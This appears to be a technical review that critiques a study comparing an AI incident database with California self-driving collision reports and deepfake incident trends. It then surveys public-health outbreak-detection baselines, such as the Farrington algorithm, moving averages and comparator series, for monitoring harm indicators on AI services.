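### The database against the collision reports

During the study period, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies with a testing permit to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone within ten days. Abraham and colleagues had 793 of these reports. They took 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the database, and compared the two series from January 2019 onwards.

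| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, with the database two months behind |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement | 0.062 |
| Breaks that PELT found | 3 in the database, 5 in the DMV series, 2 shared |

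Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7) = 0.062. The strongest correlation after shifting the counts in time isn't statistically significant either, so slow reporting can't explain the mismatch.

In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the average number of self-driving incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to heavier coverage. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the database didn't show that a large fleet had left the road.

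### Why the two records disagree

The database and the DMV series were in the same phase in 15.3% of the 85 months compared, but this figure makes the agreement look worse than it was. The two could not have agreed in 46 of those months, because the database had no incidents and the rules put it in "no evidenced occurrence", a phase the DMV series was never in. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, where chance would give about 8, which is still poor agreement.

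Low counts also limit the correlation. If the database were a random sample of the DMV's collisions, with 0.8 incidents a month out of about 11, its correlation with the DMV's monthly count would average only about 0.4, because chance would decide which collisions entered the sample. This estimate assumes that the DMV's monthly count has a standard deviation of 5. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower, but with this little data its 95% range reaches about 0.33. The test shows that the database is a poor month-by-month guide to collisions, but not how much of this is due to press bias and how much to small numbers.

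The two records also count different events. The database's self-driving incidents include a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Neither would appear in a collision report to the DMV. The DMV, however, receives reports of many minor crashes. Alam, Zhang and colleagues found in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots in 970 California autonomous vehicle crash reports* that 27.4% of the reported crashes were rear-end crashes involving a stopped self-driving car. Newspapers have little reason to cover those, and a rise in them might reflect changes in traffic more than changes in the cars' software. A fairer test would compare only California collisions above a certain severity.

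Abraham and colleagues also give the period from January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, when it is 74. They calculated with 85, because 15.3% is 13 out of 85 and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that percentage. Counting 85 months from January 2019 ends in January 2026. California DMV (2026) lists reports from January 2019 onwards and had received 915 in total by 9 January 2026, so the collision data may well have continued that far. The researchers' method fills months without incidents with zeros. If it did this for the 11 months after the database series ends, 11 of the 46 quiet months were missing data. This is a guess, but rerunning the comparison on 74 months would settle it.

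The two shared breakpoints, February 2021 and November 2024, are weak evidence of agreement because they could easily be a coincidence. *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library ruptures, describes a setting that restricts breaks to a regular grid, by default every fifth point. Every break that Abraham and colleagues report in the database and DMV comparison falls an exact multiple of five months after January 2019, as it would if they had used this default, although they name no library. A separate analysis of Cruise's collisions doesn't follow the pattern. A 74-month series has only 14 such dates. If one method picked three of them at random and another picked five, they would share at least two about 27% of the time, or 21% for an 85-month series.

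### The fall in incidents per mile

To find out whether driving had become safer, Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by the DMV's mileage from December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, but if the true rate were constant, chance would produce a trend at least this steep in either direction about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The 95% range runs from a fall of 0.065 a month to a rise of 0.019, so the data are also compatible with driving becoming more dangerous.

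Relative to their averages, the raw counts and the rate fell at similar speeds. The counts fell by 0.007 a month against an average of 0.81, or 0.9% a month, and the rate fell by 1.4% a month. The researchers nonetheless describe the rate as "declining" and the counts as "essentially flat", and suggest that growth in deployment explains the number of incidents. But growth in driving can't explain an increase in incidents, because the number of incidents didn't increase.

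Mileage didn't grow throughout the period either. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives 9,068,861 miles for the year to November 2023. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4,498,066 for the following year. Cruise's departure probably explains some of this fall.

The mileage reports also exclude cars that operate under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer the technology commercially, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). If a company moves its cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, its reported mileage falls even when the cars drive as much as before. The rate also divides incidents from anywhere by miles driven only in California, so a crash in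 Arizona raises it even though miles driven there aren't counted.

Abraham and colleagues give several other trends for self-driving incidents, which don't fit together.

| Measure | Trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly incidents, 2014–2025, count regression | Up 44% every 37 months | 0.007 |
| Monthly incidents, 2014–2025, straight line | Up 0.006 a month | 0.775 |
| Incidents per million miles, December 2020 – November 2024 | Down 0.023 a month | 0.274 |
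| Trend cited for comparison with deepfakes | Down steeply | Below 0.001 |

The researchers suggest that the first two differ because they measure time in different units, but changing the units would change only the slope, not its p-value. With the variance they report, a rise of 0.006 a month over 128 months should have a p-value below 0.01. The steep fall in the last row may come from an earlier version of the analysis that dated incidents by when reports appeared, since the researchers mention a declining trend under that method.

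The researchers could have made better use of the official data. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) covers a yearly total about 800,000 miles below the previous year's, so mileage figures exist for the period before December 2020. Dividing the DMV's collision counts by its mileage figures would have given a crash rate that doesn't depend on the press, at least for test driving. Instead, the researchers based the DMV phases in their test on collision counts, which rise when companies drive more.

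Such a rate will soon be available for commercial driving too. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the collision and mileage reports required since 28 April 2026 for cars under deployment permits. The total number of reports should jump that month because the rules now cover more cars. Counting testing and deployment reports separately would avoid a false alert.

### Experts in place of a formula

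Because the formula couldn't recover the DMV's phases from the database, Abraham and colleagues propose that experts declare the phase, as health officials do in an epidemic. Experts can use facts that aren't in a monthly count, such as which companies operate where and whether a regulator can order them to stop. According to the paper's abstract, the self-driving case shows that an informed panel can declare the phase.

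The researchers read the database entries themselves instead of convening a panel. They left out Tesla's cars because a human supervises them, and picked three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that they link to Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's suspension in October 2023. They write that they identified two of the most important breaks in the official data this way, apparently those in December 2021 and August 2023.

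They deliberately ignored companies' safety reports, but they don't describe any step to keep the DMV data from influencing their reading. They had analysed those data in the same paper, and Cruise's suspension was widely known. The match is also loose. June 2022 is six months from the nearest DMV break, and October 2023 is two months from one. With five breaks in 74 months, a month picked at random has about a 76% chance of being within six months of a break and a 34% chance of being within two. Their first turning point also came late. The DMV collision reports that Alam and colleagues studied go back to October 2014, 16 months before the incident that supposedly introduced the risk to California.

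The method's main limitation is its assumption that changes in the number of incidents come mostly from changes in mileage. The researchers reason that no company wants to make its cars more dangerous, and they accept that their interpretation detects changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. But the assumption rules out the case an incident monitor is meant to catch, in which a company makes its cars more dangerous by accident.

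A blind test would take fairly little effort. Several experts could separately read the database entries for a state or company they don't follow closely, without seeing official data, and write down when they think the risk changed. Comparing their dates with each other and with the collision record would show whether the experts agree and whether they do better than PELT.

### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

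Abraham and colleagues had data on 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by adding up the GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks on a code-sharing website, of eight deepfake programs. They halved each star's weight after 24 months because old software falls out of use. Stars measure programmers' interest rather than the number of fake videos, and they miss commercial apps.

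The researchers then used a regression to predict each month's incidents from this exposure, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve over time. The "excess risk" is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the predicted one. Using PELT, they found that it was low until February 2022 and stayed higher for the following 43 months. They conclude that deepfakes changed irreversibly in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and call the later period "endemic and unmitigated". Their six-phase rules classify the same period as "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode this because they knew of no outside intervention that had reduced the risk.

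They write that the break coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but Roop didn't exist until 14 months after the supposed break. ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to 28 May 2023, and a copy of its code history, roop (2023), starts on the same day. The paper's own appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion". For FaceFusion, NewReleases' *github facefusion/facefusion 2.3.0* documents a version from about February 2024 but doesn't show when the first version appeared. Roop can't have caused a rise in early 2022, so the explanation needs at least one other tool.

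The raw data fit a later date better.

| Period | Incidents a month | Excess risk, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

These periods come from the researchers' own analysis with a lower PELT penalty. Incidents rose almost tenfold at the start of 2023. The last ten months of 2022, which the main analysis already classed as "endemic", fall in a period with fewer than one incident a month. The busiest period, in 2025, has almost average excess risk because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per user or the exposure measure had grown faster than incidents had.

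The low excess risk in 2020 and 2021 may be an artefact. Most months in those years had no incidents, and zero has no logarithm, so the calculation must use a small number instead. The paper doesn't specify which number. If an analyst uses 0.5, a month without incidents scores +0.92 when the regression predicts 0.2 incidents, and −0.69 when it predicts 1. The score falls only because the predicted number is higher.

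The researchers' main example of a successful policy has a similar problem. They report that risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations between the three months before TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 and the three months after. At the rates in the table, those six months would contain one or two incidents in total.

### What the sensitivity checks cover

Abraham and colleagues repeated the deepfake analysis with different settings and always found a low period followed by a high one, but the date of the change varied. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months for the stars, the main break came in February 2022. With 24 months, the setting in the main analysis, it came in September 2021. With lower PELT penalties, the largest rise came in January 2023. The main deepfake breaks also fall on a five-month grid, so a break in March 2022 means only that the change was closer to March 2022 than to October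 2021 or August 2022. The checks support an increase at some point between late 2021 and early 2023, which is also visible in the raw counts.

The researchers also varied the threshold between low and high risk and found the same result for every value between −0.05 and +0.43. This was inevitable, because those two values are the average risks of the first and last segments, so any threshold between them separates the segments.

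Another setting controls how much random variation the regression allows. The researchers chose 1.5, although 0.5 fitted the data better, because lower values produced a signal too smooth for PELT to find breaks in. In any monitoring system, choosing a model so that a later step can find a change makes false alarms more likely. The researchers report that the pattern also appeared at 0.5, which reduces the concern here.

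None of these checks replaces the stars with another measure of exposure or leaves out the attention adjustment. The curve over time already predicts part of any steady growth in harm, so the excess risk shows only departures from that growth.

### When incidents cause the attention

The attention adjustment assumes that searches for "deepfake" raise the number of reports without being a sign of harm. The regression estimates that a month with searches 24 points higher on Google's 100-point scale (one standard deviation) has 1.88 times as many incidents, other things being equal. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.85 to 4.2.

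But serious incidents also make people search. Abraham and colleagues mention the deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024 as a case that can multiply worldwide attention by ten. Suppose the number of harmful deepfakes doubles from 5 to 10 in a month, the database records them all, and the shock raises searches by 24 points. The regression would then predict 5 × 1.88 = 9.4 incidents. Because the actual count of 10 is close to that prediction, the adjustment would hide the doubling.

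In another month, a television drama about deepfakes might raise searches by the same amount without any change in harm. Journalists would look harder, and the database would record 9.4 incidents instead of 5. Here the adjustment correctly removes the increase. The monthly counts and searches are nearly identical in the two cases, so no regression on those two series can distinguish them. Google faced the same difficulty when it dampened flu searches that rose with news coverage.

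The database can generate attention too. In early 2026 its blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale", attributing it to a study. Such a story can prompt more searches and reports. GitHub stars may also reflect attention, since people often use them to bookmark a program they have read about. Dividing by stars would then remove some of the effect of attention, and the regression would remove it a second time.

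Using searches from the week before an incident would help a little, because that incident can't have prompted them, although earlier incidents of the same kind may have. Searches about AI in general should depend less on any one deepfake, but they are a weaker guide to how hard journalists are looking for deepfakes.

An analyst could test the attention adjustment by adjusting the database's self-driving incidents for searches about self-driving cars, then checking whether the result follows the DMV's collision reports more closely than the unadjusted count does. Abraham and colleagues applied the adjustment only to deepfakes, where they had no official record to check it against.

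## Statistical baselines that adjust for changes in behaviour

The simplest alert compares each day's measurement with a fixed expected value. An operator can instead adjust the expected value for who is using the service, how much they use it and what else is happening at the time, then look for measurements above it. Public-health agencies have done this for decades, and researchers have tested the methods by simulating outbreaks on dates they chose. Most of the evidence therefore comes from disease counts rather than chatbot data.

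### Reweighting to a fixed usage mix

If the usage mix is the problem, the operator can hold it constant. This means calculating the flag rate separately for each group of conversations, then averaging the groups by their shares in the baseline period instead of their shares today:

**reweighted share = sum over groups of (baseline share of traffic × today's flag rate)**

In the earlier example, ordinary conversations make up 90% of the baseline and emotional conversations 10%. The flag rate for ordinary conversations stays at 0.2%.

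| Day | Emotional share of traffic | Flag rate in emotional group | Raw flagged share | Reweighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 2% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| More emotional use, no fault | 20% | 2% | 0.56% | 0.38% |
| Less emotional use, faulty update | 5% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 0.56% |

The false alert disappears, because the reweighted share goes back to 0.38%. The hidden fault appears at 0.56%, far above the threshold of 0.44%.

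The operator can also split a change in the raw share into a part due to the mix of conversations and a part due to the rates within groups. For the hidden fault, changing the mix while keeping the old rates lowers the share from 0.38% to 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.29%, a mix effect of −0.09 percentage points. The higher rate for emotional conversations then adds 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09 points, which cancels the mix effect and leaves the raw share at 0.38%.

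The split depends on whether the rates or the mix is changed first. Changing the rates first gives +0.18 and −0.18 points. With today's mix, the fault adds 0.09 points to the flag rate, or 90 extra flags a day on a service with 100,000 daily conversations. If emotional use went back to normal, the fault would add 0.18 points. The smaller figure is more useful to an engineer deciding how many cases need a follow-up today, but the larger one is a better guide to how bad the update is.

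Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. If emotional conversations fell to 0.5% of traffic, the operator would have only 500 a day to estimate a rate that has a weight of one tenth in the total. The standard deviation of the reweighted share would be about 0.064 points, over three times the usual figure, and a threshold three standard deviations above the baseline would be 0.57%. After the faulty update, the share would have a slightly less than even chance of exceeding that threshold on any one day.

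### Changes inside a group

Reweighting assumes that each group contains the same mix of conversations as before. Suppose the emotional group is 90% everyday troubles, of which the classifier flags 1%, and 10% crises, of which it flags 11%, so the group's overall flag rate is the usual 2%. If crises grow to 28% of the group, its flag rate rises to 0.72 × 1% + 0.28 × 11% = 3.8%. The reweighted share is then 0.56%, the same as after the faulty update, even though nothing is wrong with the system.

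Separating crises from everyday troubles fixes this case, but the same problem can occur within the new groups, as it may have within the topics that Sharma and colleagues tracked. Finer groups also contain fewer conversations. With 100 groups of 1,000 conversations a day, an ordinary group would typically have two flags a day, too few to learn much from.

Reweighting can also cause an error when the system itself changes the mix of conversations. An update that makes a chatbot warmer may draw people into more emotional conversations, and reweighting would remove that shift from the measure even though it is arguably part of the update's effect. It makes sense to plot the raw share next to the reweighted one and to investigate a gap between them that opens just after a release.

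### A regression for counts

Reweighting deals with the mix but not with exam seasons, weekends or growth. For those, public-health statisticians usually fit a regression to past counts:

**log(expected count) = log(exposure) + constant + trend + season + known events**

Because the equation adds logarithms, its effects multiply. Suppose the service normally gets 380 flags from 100,000 conversations, and the flag rate is 10% above average on Mondays and 20% above average in exam weeks. On a Monday in exam week with 150,000 conversations, the expected count is 380 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.2 ≈ 752. A count of 800 flags that day would be only 6% above the regression's estimate, though more than double a fixed baseline of 380.

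England's health service uses a model of this kind, called RAMMIE, for routine surveillance. According to *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, the model includes terms for the day of the week, the month and public holidays. Its exposure is either the number of patients registered with family doctors or the total activity that day, depending on the data source.

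A poorly chosen exposure can create false alerts and hide real changes. During March 2020, many people in England stopped going to hospital for anything but breathing problems. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, an account of how this affected surveillance, reports that acute respiratory infections rose dramatically as a percentage of emergency visits, although their number was about the same as in the preceding winter or slightly lower. Heart patients remained a stable percentage of visits while their number fell by almost half. Dividing by total visits would have produced an alert for respiratory infections but missed the more worrying fall in heart patients. On an AI service, a burst of automated coding requests could similarly dilute the share of flagged conversations, so the exposure should count only use in which the harm could occur.

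The regression also needs a realistic estimate of how much counts vary. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson distribution, has a variance equal to the expected count, so an expected count of 380 flags has a standard deviation of about 19.5. Real counts vary more than that, so statisticians let the variance be a multiple of the expected count. If the variance is four times the expected count, the standard deviation doubles to 39 and a three-standard-deviation threshold rises from 438 flags to 497.

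Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, simulated 12 years of weekly counts for 42 combinations of level, trend, season and spread. They added outbreaks of known size and tested 21 detection methods on the last 49 weeks. Two of the methods used the same equation for the expected count but made different assumptions about variance. The Poisson version detected 67.8% of outbreaks and raised a false alarm in 3.3% of weeks without one. The *negative binomial* version, which allows for extra variance, detected 44.8% of outbreaks and raised a false alarm in 0.7% of weeks without one.

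A trend term can reduce false alarms when counts are rising, but it can also hide a steady rise in harm. Across all 21 methods, false alarms were 2.75 times as common in series with a rising trend, after adjustment for the series' other features. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* found that leaving the trend out of RAMMIE made false alarms much more common in some rising series and brought little benefit elsewhere. But a regression can't distinguish growth in harmless use from growth in harm. If an AI system's harm rate rises by 2% a month for a year, the fitted trend will predict another 2% rise the next month, so the count will look normal if the rise continues.

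Terms for known events have a similar weakness when the event coincides with a release. If a news story breaks on release day, a term for that week would absorb the whole excess, including any part due to the release. The effect of a recurring event such as exam weeks is easy to estimate from several past seasons.

Allowing for outside conditions can also shorten the detection delay. Kulessa, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance*, compared three versions of an algorithm called WSARE on 100 simulated streams of patients. The first takes its expected values from the same weekday five to eight weeks earlier. The second uses all past days with the same season, weather, flu level and type of day. The third uses all past data to learn a Bayesian network (a model of which variables influence which) of how those conditions affect the patients. The versions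 scored 3.81, 1.61 and 1.33 respectively on a summary of delay at false-alarm rates below 5%, where lower is better. The test probably favours the third version, because the researchers who invented WSARE also built the simulator, and it generates its patients from a Bayesian network.

### The Farrington algorithm and its revision

The best-studied regression of this kind is the Farrington algorithm, which England and Wales have used since the early 1990s to look for outbreaks in weekly laboratory reports. It runs every week on more than 3,300 kinds of organism, so nobody can tune it by hand for each one. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe the original version, which works like this:

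1. Take the same week in each of the past five years, with three weeks on either side. This gives 35 baseline weeks.
2. Fit a count regression to them, with a trend only if there is evidence of one.
3. Give less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, which may be old outbreaks, and fit again.
4. Calculate the expected count for the current week, and a threshold that an ordinary week would exceed with a small probability, typically 0.5%.
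5. Divide the excess over the expected count by the distance from the expected count to the threshold. Flag the organism if this *exceedance score* is 1 or more, provided there were at least five cases in the past four weeks.

If laboratories report 41 cases when 20 are expected and the threshold is 35, the score is (41 − 20)/(35 − 20) = 1.4. Staff can then rank the flagged organisms by score and start with the highest.

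Step 3 prevents an old outbreak from raising the baseline and hiding a new one, but it also caused false alarms. In a conference abstract, Noufaily and colleagues (2012) concluded that the system raised too many of them because it relied on too few baseline weeks and reduced the weight of high weeks too drastically. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2013) published a revision in a paper with the same title, *An improved algorithm for outbreak detection in multiple surveillance systems*, when the system had run for nearly two decades. The original treated a past week as suspicious if its count was more than roughly one standard deviation above the expected value. In bell-shaped data, about one ordinary week in six is that high. Reducing the weight of all these weeks makes both the expected value and the spread too small, so the threshold ends up too low.

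| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline weeks | Seven a year for five years | All weeks in five years, with a seasonal factor of ten levels |
| Trend | Only if statistically significant | Always |
| Past weeks that lose weight | More than 1 standard deviation high | More than 2.58 standard deviations high |
| Distribution for the threshold | Normal approximation | Negative binomial |

Bédubourg and Le Strat tested the setting of 2.58, which only about one ordinary week in 200 exceeds. Always including the trend keeps the expected value from jumping merely because the trend passes a significance test one week and fails it the next.

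To test the revision, Enki's team needed realistic series with outbreaks on known dates. They took 20 years of real counts, separated each disease's series into a baseline and its apparent outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by exactly a year, and recombined the two. The moved outbreaks kept their shapes and season but fell in weeks unrelated to the original ones. Of 2,304 diseases with enough years of data, 959 had enough cases to be useful.

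| Test | Algorithm | Weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enki and colleagues | Original | 1.63% | 57% |
| | Revised, negative binomial | 0.76% | 51% |
| | Revised, normal approximation | 0.87% | 53% |
| Bédubourg and Le Strat | Original | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| | Revised | 1.0% | 43.3% |

For 959 diseases, the first pair of rates works out to about 16 false alarms a week with the original and 7 with the negative binomial version. Fewer false alarms came with a few more missed outbreaks in Enki's test and many more in the other test. Among outbreaks of 11 weeks or more that all three versions caught, the original took 1.3 weeks on average to detect them and the revisions took more than 2.4.

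These figures don't show how much of the gain the original could have achieved simply by raising its threshold, because the algorithms were running at different false-alarm rates. Enki and colleagues tried to address this with a score that combines misses and false alarms, on which the revised versions did about 5% better overall. The original still scored better in weeks with an outbreak, so someone who cares much more about misses than false alarms might prefer it. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) used a cleaner design for this purpose. It added 310 simulated outbreaks to real counts from the Seattle area and compared six algorithms at the same alert rate of 1%.

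In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulation, the plain regression with extra variance had a lower false alarm rate (0.7%) and detected more outbreaks (44.8%) than the revised Farrington algorithm. This is less impressive because they generated the data from the same equation that the regression fits, whereas real series contain changes that no equation accounts for. They acknowledge that all their trends also went upwards, which makes outbreaks easier to detect.

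They concluded that none of the 21 methods was good enough for a large surveillance system. Most of the methods that caught over 80% of outbreaks raised false alarms in 9% to 44% of weeks. Even with the revised Farrington algorithm, only 58% of alarms were right, in a simulation where 6.2% of weeks belonged to an outbreak. If faults in an AI service affected 1% of weeks and the algorithm had the same detection and false alarm rates, about 17% of its alarms would be right.

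Modelling many small series together can sometimes improve the baseline for each. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* simulated sick leave at 50 companies and fitted one model to all of them that allowed for differences between companies. The model's false-alarm rate was closer to the intended 2.5% than the revised Farrington algorithm's in all 32 scenarios. An operator monitoring dozens of languages or products could do something similar.

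### Resetting a baseline after a known change

Permanent changes make older data misleading. In July 2013, England introduced a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of diarrhoea and vomiting in small children. *Updating syndromic surveillance baselines following public health interventions* explains that Public Health England had to readjust its baselines because the vaccine reduced the disease.

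In *Adapting Syndromic Surveillance Baselines After Public Health Interventions*, Morbey, Elliot and colleagues (2020) looked back at how far observed counts were from the baselines before and after a vaccine was introduced. They concluded that adjusted baselines gave fewer false alarms and a better chance of detecting real threats, and that allowing for changes in the seasonal pattern was particularly important.

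Suppose clinics used to see 200 cases of stomach illness a day in spring, when rotavirus was common, and 100 in autumn. A rotavirus vaccine then cuts the spring figure to 120 but doesn't change the autumn one, so the average falls 27%, from 150 to 110. An analyst who lowers the whole baseline by 27% will expect 147 cases a day in spring and 73 in autumn. Every ordinary autumn day will then look 37% too high and set off false alarms, while a spring outbreak would have to add 27 cases a day just to reach the expected value. The analyst has to re-estimate the seasonal pattern as well as the level, which takes at least a year of new data unless someone can predict the vaccine's effect.

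Resetting was safe here because the vaccine had a known date and nobody suspected it of causing diarrhoea outbreaks. Resetting is much riskier after the release of a new model, when AI operators will most want to do it because the indicator has moved and the old data no longer seem relevant. If the release is faulty, a baseline estimated from the following month would include the fault's effects, so the fault would look normal. Before accepting the new level, somebody should read a random sample of conversations from before and after the release. If only the classifier is new, the operator can run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations and shift the baseline by the difference.

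### Baselines that follow the data

Many monitors avoid the decision to reset by updating the baseline every day. A common version is the exponentially weighted moving average:

**new baseline = old baseline + *w* × (today's value − old baseline)**

The smoothing weight *w* is the fraction of the gap between the measure and its baseline that the baseline closes each day. With *w* = 0.1, a sudden, lasting rise of 20% puts the measure 20% above the baseline on the first day, 18% on the second, 16.2% on the third and 14.6% on the fourth. If the alert threshold is 15%, the alerts stop automatically on the fourth day, whether the rise came from a harmless change or a fault.

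A gradual fault may never cause an alert, because the baseline follows it. Suppose the indicator starts at 100 and rises by 1 each day. Each day the gap between the indicator and the baseline grows by 1, and the baseline then closes a tenth of it. The gap stops growing once a tenth of it equals the daily rise, so it settles at 1/0.1 = 10.

| Day | Indicator | Baseline before the day's update | Gap |
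|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 103.5 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 130 | 120.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 190 | 10 |

With a threshold of 15% of the starting level, the alert never fires, even though the indicator doubles in 100 days. In general, a steady rise goes undetected if the daily increase is smaller than the smoothing weight times the threshold, which here is 1.5% of the starting level per day. Halving the weight to 0.05 would let the gap grow towards 20 and trigger an alert on day 28, but the harmless jump of 20% would then cause alerts for six days instead of three.

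Shorter baseline windows are even less likely to flag a gradual rise. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* describes a method tested by New York City's health department, which compares a day's emergency visits with the average of seven earlier days and raises an alert at three standard deviations. If visits rise by the same number every day, the latest count is always four days' increase above the average of the previous seven days. The standard deviation of those seven days also includes the rise, and is about 2.16 days' increase. The ratio is 4/2.16 ≈ 1.85 however steep the rise is, so it can reach 3 only through random variation. The final version in New York adjusted for total visits, which would remove a rise caused by population growth but not one caused by disease.

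The outbreak simulations barely test for this danger, because almost all the cases in each of Bédubourg and Le Strat's outbreaks arrived within about three weeks. A method that absorbs a four-month rise into its baseline could still do well on them. A simple protection is to store the baseline at regular intervals and compare today's with the one from three or six months ago. The monitoring team should be able to explain any large change, such as 40%.

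### Comparator series

All of these methods predict the indicator from its own past. A comparator series adds information about the present.

*Difference-in-differences*, a method that economists use to evaluate policies, subtracts the comparator's change from the change in the series of interest. Counts of different sizes are best compared on a log scale:

**estimated effect = log(own count after ÷ before) − log(comparator after ÷ before)**

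Suppose weekly complaints about an operator's chatbot rise from 200 to 360 in the week of a new release, just as a widely read article about chatbots appears. Complaints about a rival rise from 100 to 150. If the article alone had raised both counts by 50%, the operator would have received 300 complaints, so the excess is 60, or 20%. The formula gives ln(360/200) − ln(150/100) ≈ 0.588 − 0.405 ≈ 0.18, which is the logarithm of 1.2. Subtracting the raw increases (160 − 50) would put the excess at 110, which is too high because the operator started with twice as many complaints as the rival.

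The calculation relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that the two series would have changed by the same proportion without the fault. Nobody can check this for the week in question, but past weeks help show whether the rival is a good comparator. If complaints about the two companies rose and fell together during the last five news stories, the assumption is reasonable.

It's often hard to find one series that behaves like the operator's. *Synthetic control* builds one from several. The analyst takes a period before the suspected fault and chooses weights for the comparators, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimise

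**sum over past weeks of (own count − weighted average of comparators)²**

and then keeps the weights fixed. Say the best match is 70% of series A and 30% of series B, all measured as complaints per million users. In the week of the release, A is at 120 and B at 90, so the expected value is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 90 = 111. The operator's own figure is 150, an excess of 39. To judge whether 39 is a lot, the analyst can repeat the exercise for each comparator as if it had released the model. If several of them show gaps of 30 or 40, the result means little.

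Both methods fail if the fault also affects the comparator. Series A might track complaints about a product that runs on the same faulty model under another brand. If the fault adds 50 complaints there, A rises to 170, the expected value rises to 146, and the apparent excess falls from 39 to 4. Dissatisfied users can also contaminate a comparator by switching to a rival product and complaining about that instead. Products that share nothing with the operator's are less exposed to contamination, but they are also less likely to react to the same news in the same way. Keeping a random group of users on the old version avoids most of this trade-off, but only the operator can do that.

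Contamination can also cause false alarms. If the rival fixes a bug in the week of the release and its complaints fall by 20%, the operator's unchanged complaints will look 25% too high.

Comparing each data series with many others gives some protection against shifts in behaviour. *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Reis, Kohane and Mandl, 2007) describes a system designed to keep working during an Olympic Games or an epidemic, when the number of people going to hospital can change abruptly. It uses daily counts of respiratory, gastrointestinal and total visits at five hospitals, and models the ratio of each of these 15 series to every other, 210 ratios in all. Each ratio has its own trend, weekly pattern and seasonal pattern. Each day, the system ranks each ratio's error against that ratio's past errors, then averages the ranks of the 14 ratios with the same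 numerator. If one hospital's respiratory visits are high relative to nearly all the other series, the average is high and the system raises an alert.

A fall in any one of the 14 comparators has little effect on their average unless the fall is extreme. Reis and colleagues warn that when there is only one comparator, a substantial fall in it triggers a false alarm.

They trained the method on 1,214 days of real visits and tested it on the next 405, with simulated outbreaks and simulated shifts in hospital use. It detected local outbreaks better than a model of each series on its own and was less affected by the shifts. They also checked the assumption that ratios stay stable against a real surge, when emergency visits rose by 5% during the 2000 Olympics in Sydney. Compared with the same period a year earlier, the share of visits for injuries went from 21.50% to 21.53%, and the share for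 gastroenteritis went from 5.84% to 5.75%.

That is reassuring about tourists, but the surge was only 5%, and the researchers say they would have preferred a larger one. English hospitals in March 2020 are a harder case because people stayed away for some complaints and not for others. Ratios between respiratory visits and other visits moved sharply even though respiratory visits did not rise. The method is also designed to detect local trouble, so it would miss an outbreak that raised every series by the same proportion and left the ratios unchanged. For an AI company, comparing language groups or cloud platforms with each other could expose a fault in one of them, as it might have with Anthropic's routing error, but it would miss a model update that made every group's answers equally worse.

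### Human review at Carnegie Mellon

Sometimes the data are so unstable that no baseline stays accurate for long. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects American public-health data from many sources and checks up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group got tens of thousands of alerts a day when it used ordinary alerts, which measured each point's distance from a moving baseline in standard deviations. Even if the data were normally distributed, limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline would produce about 13,500 alerts a day from 5 million points.

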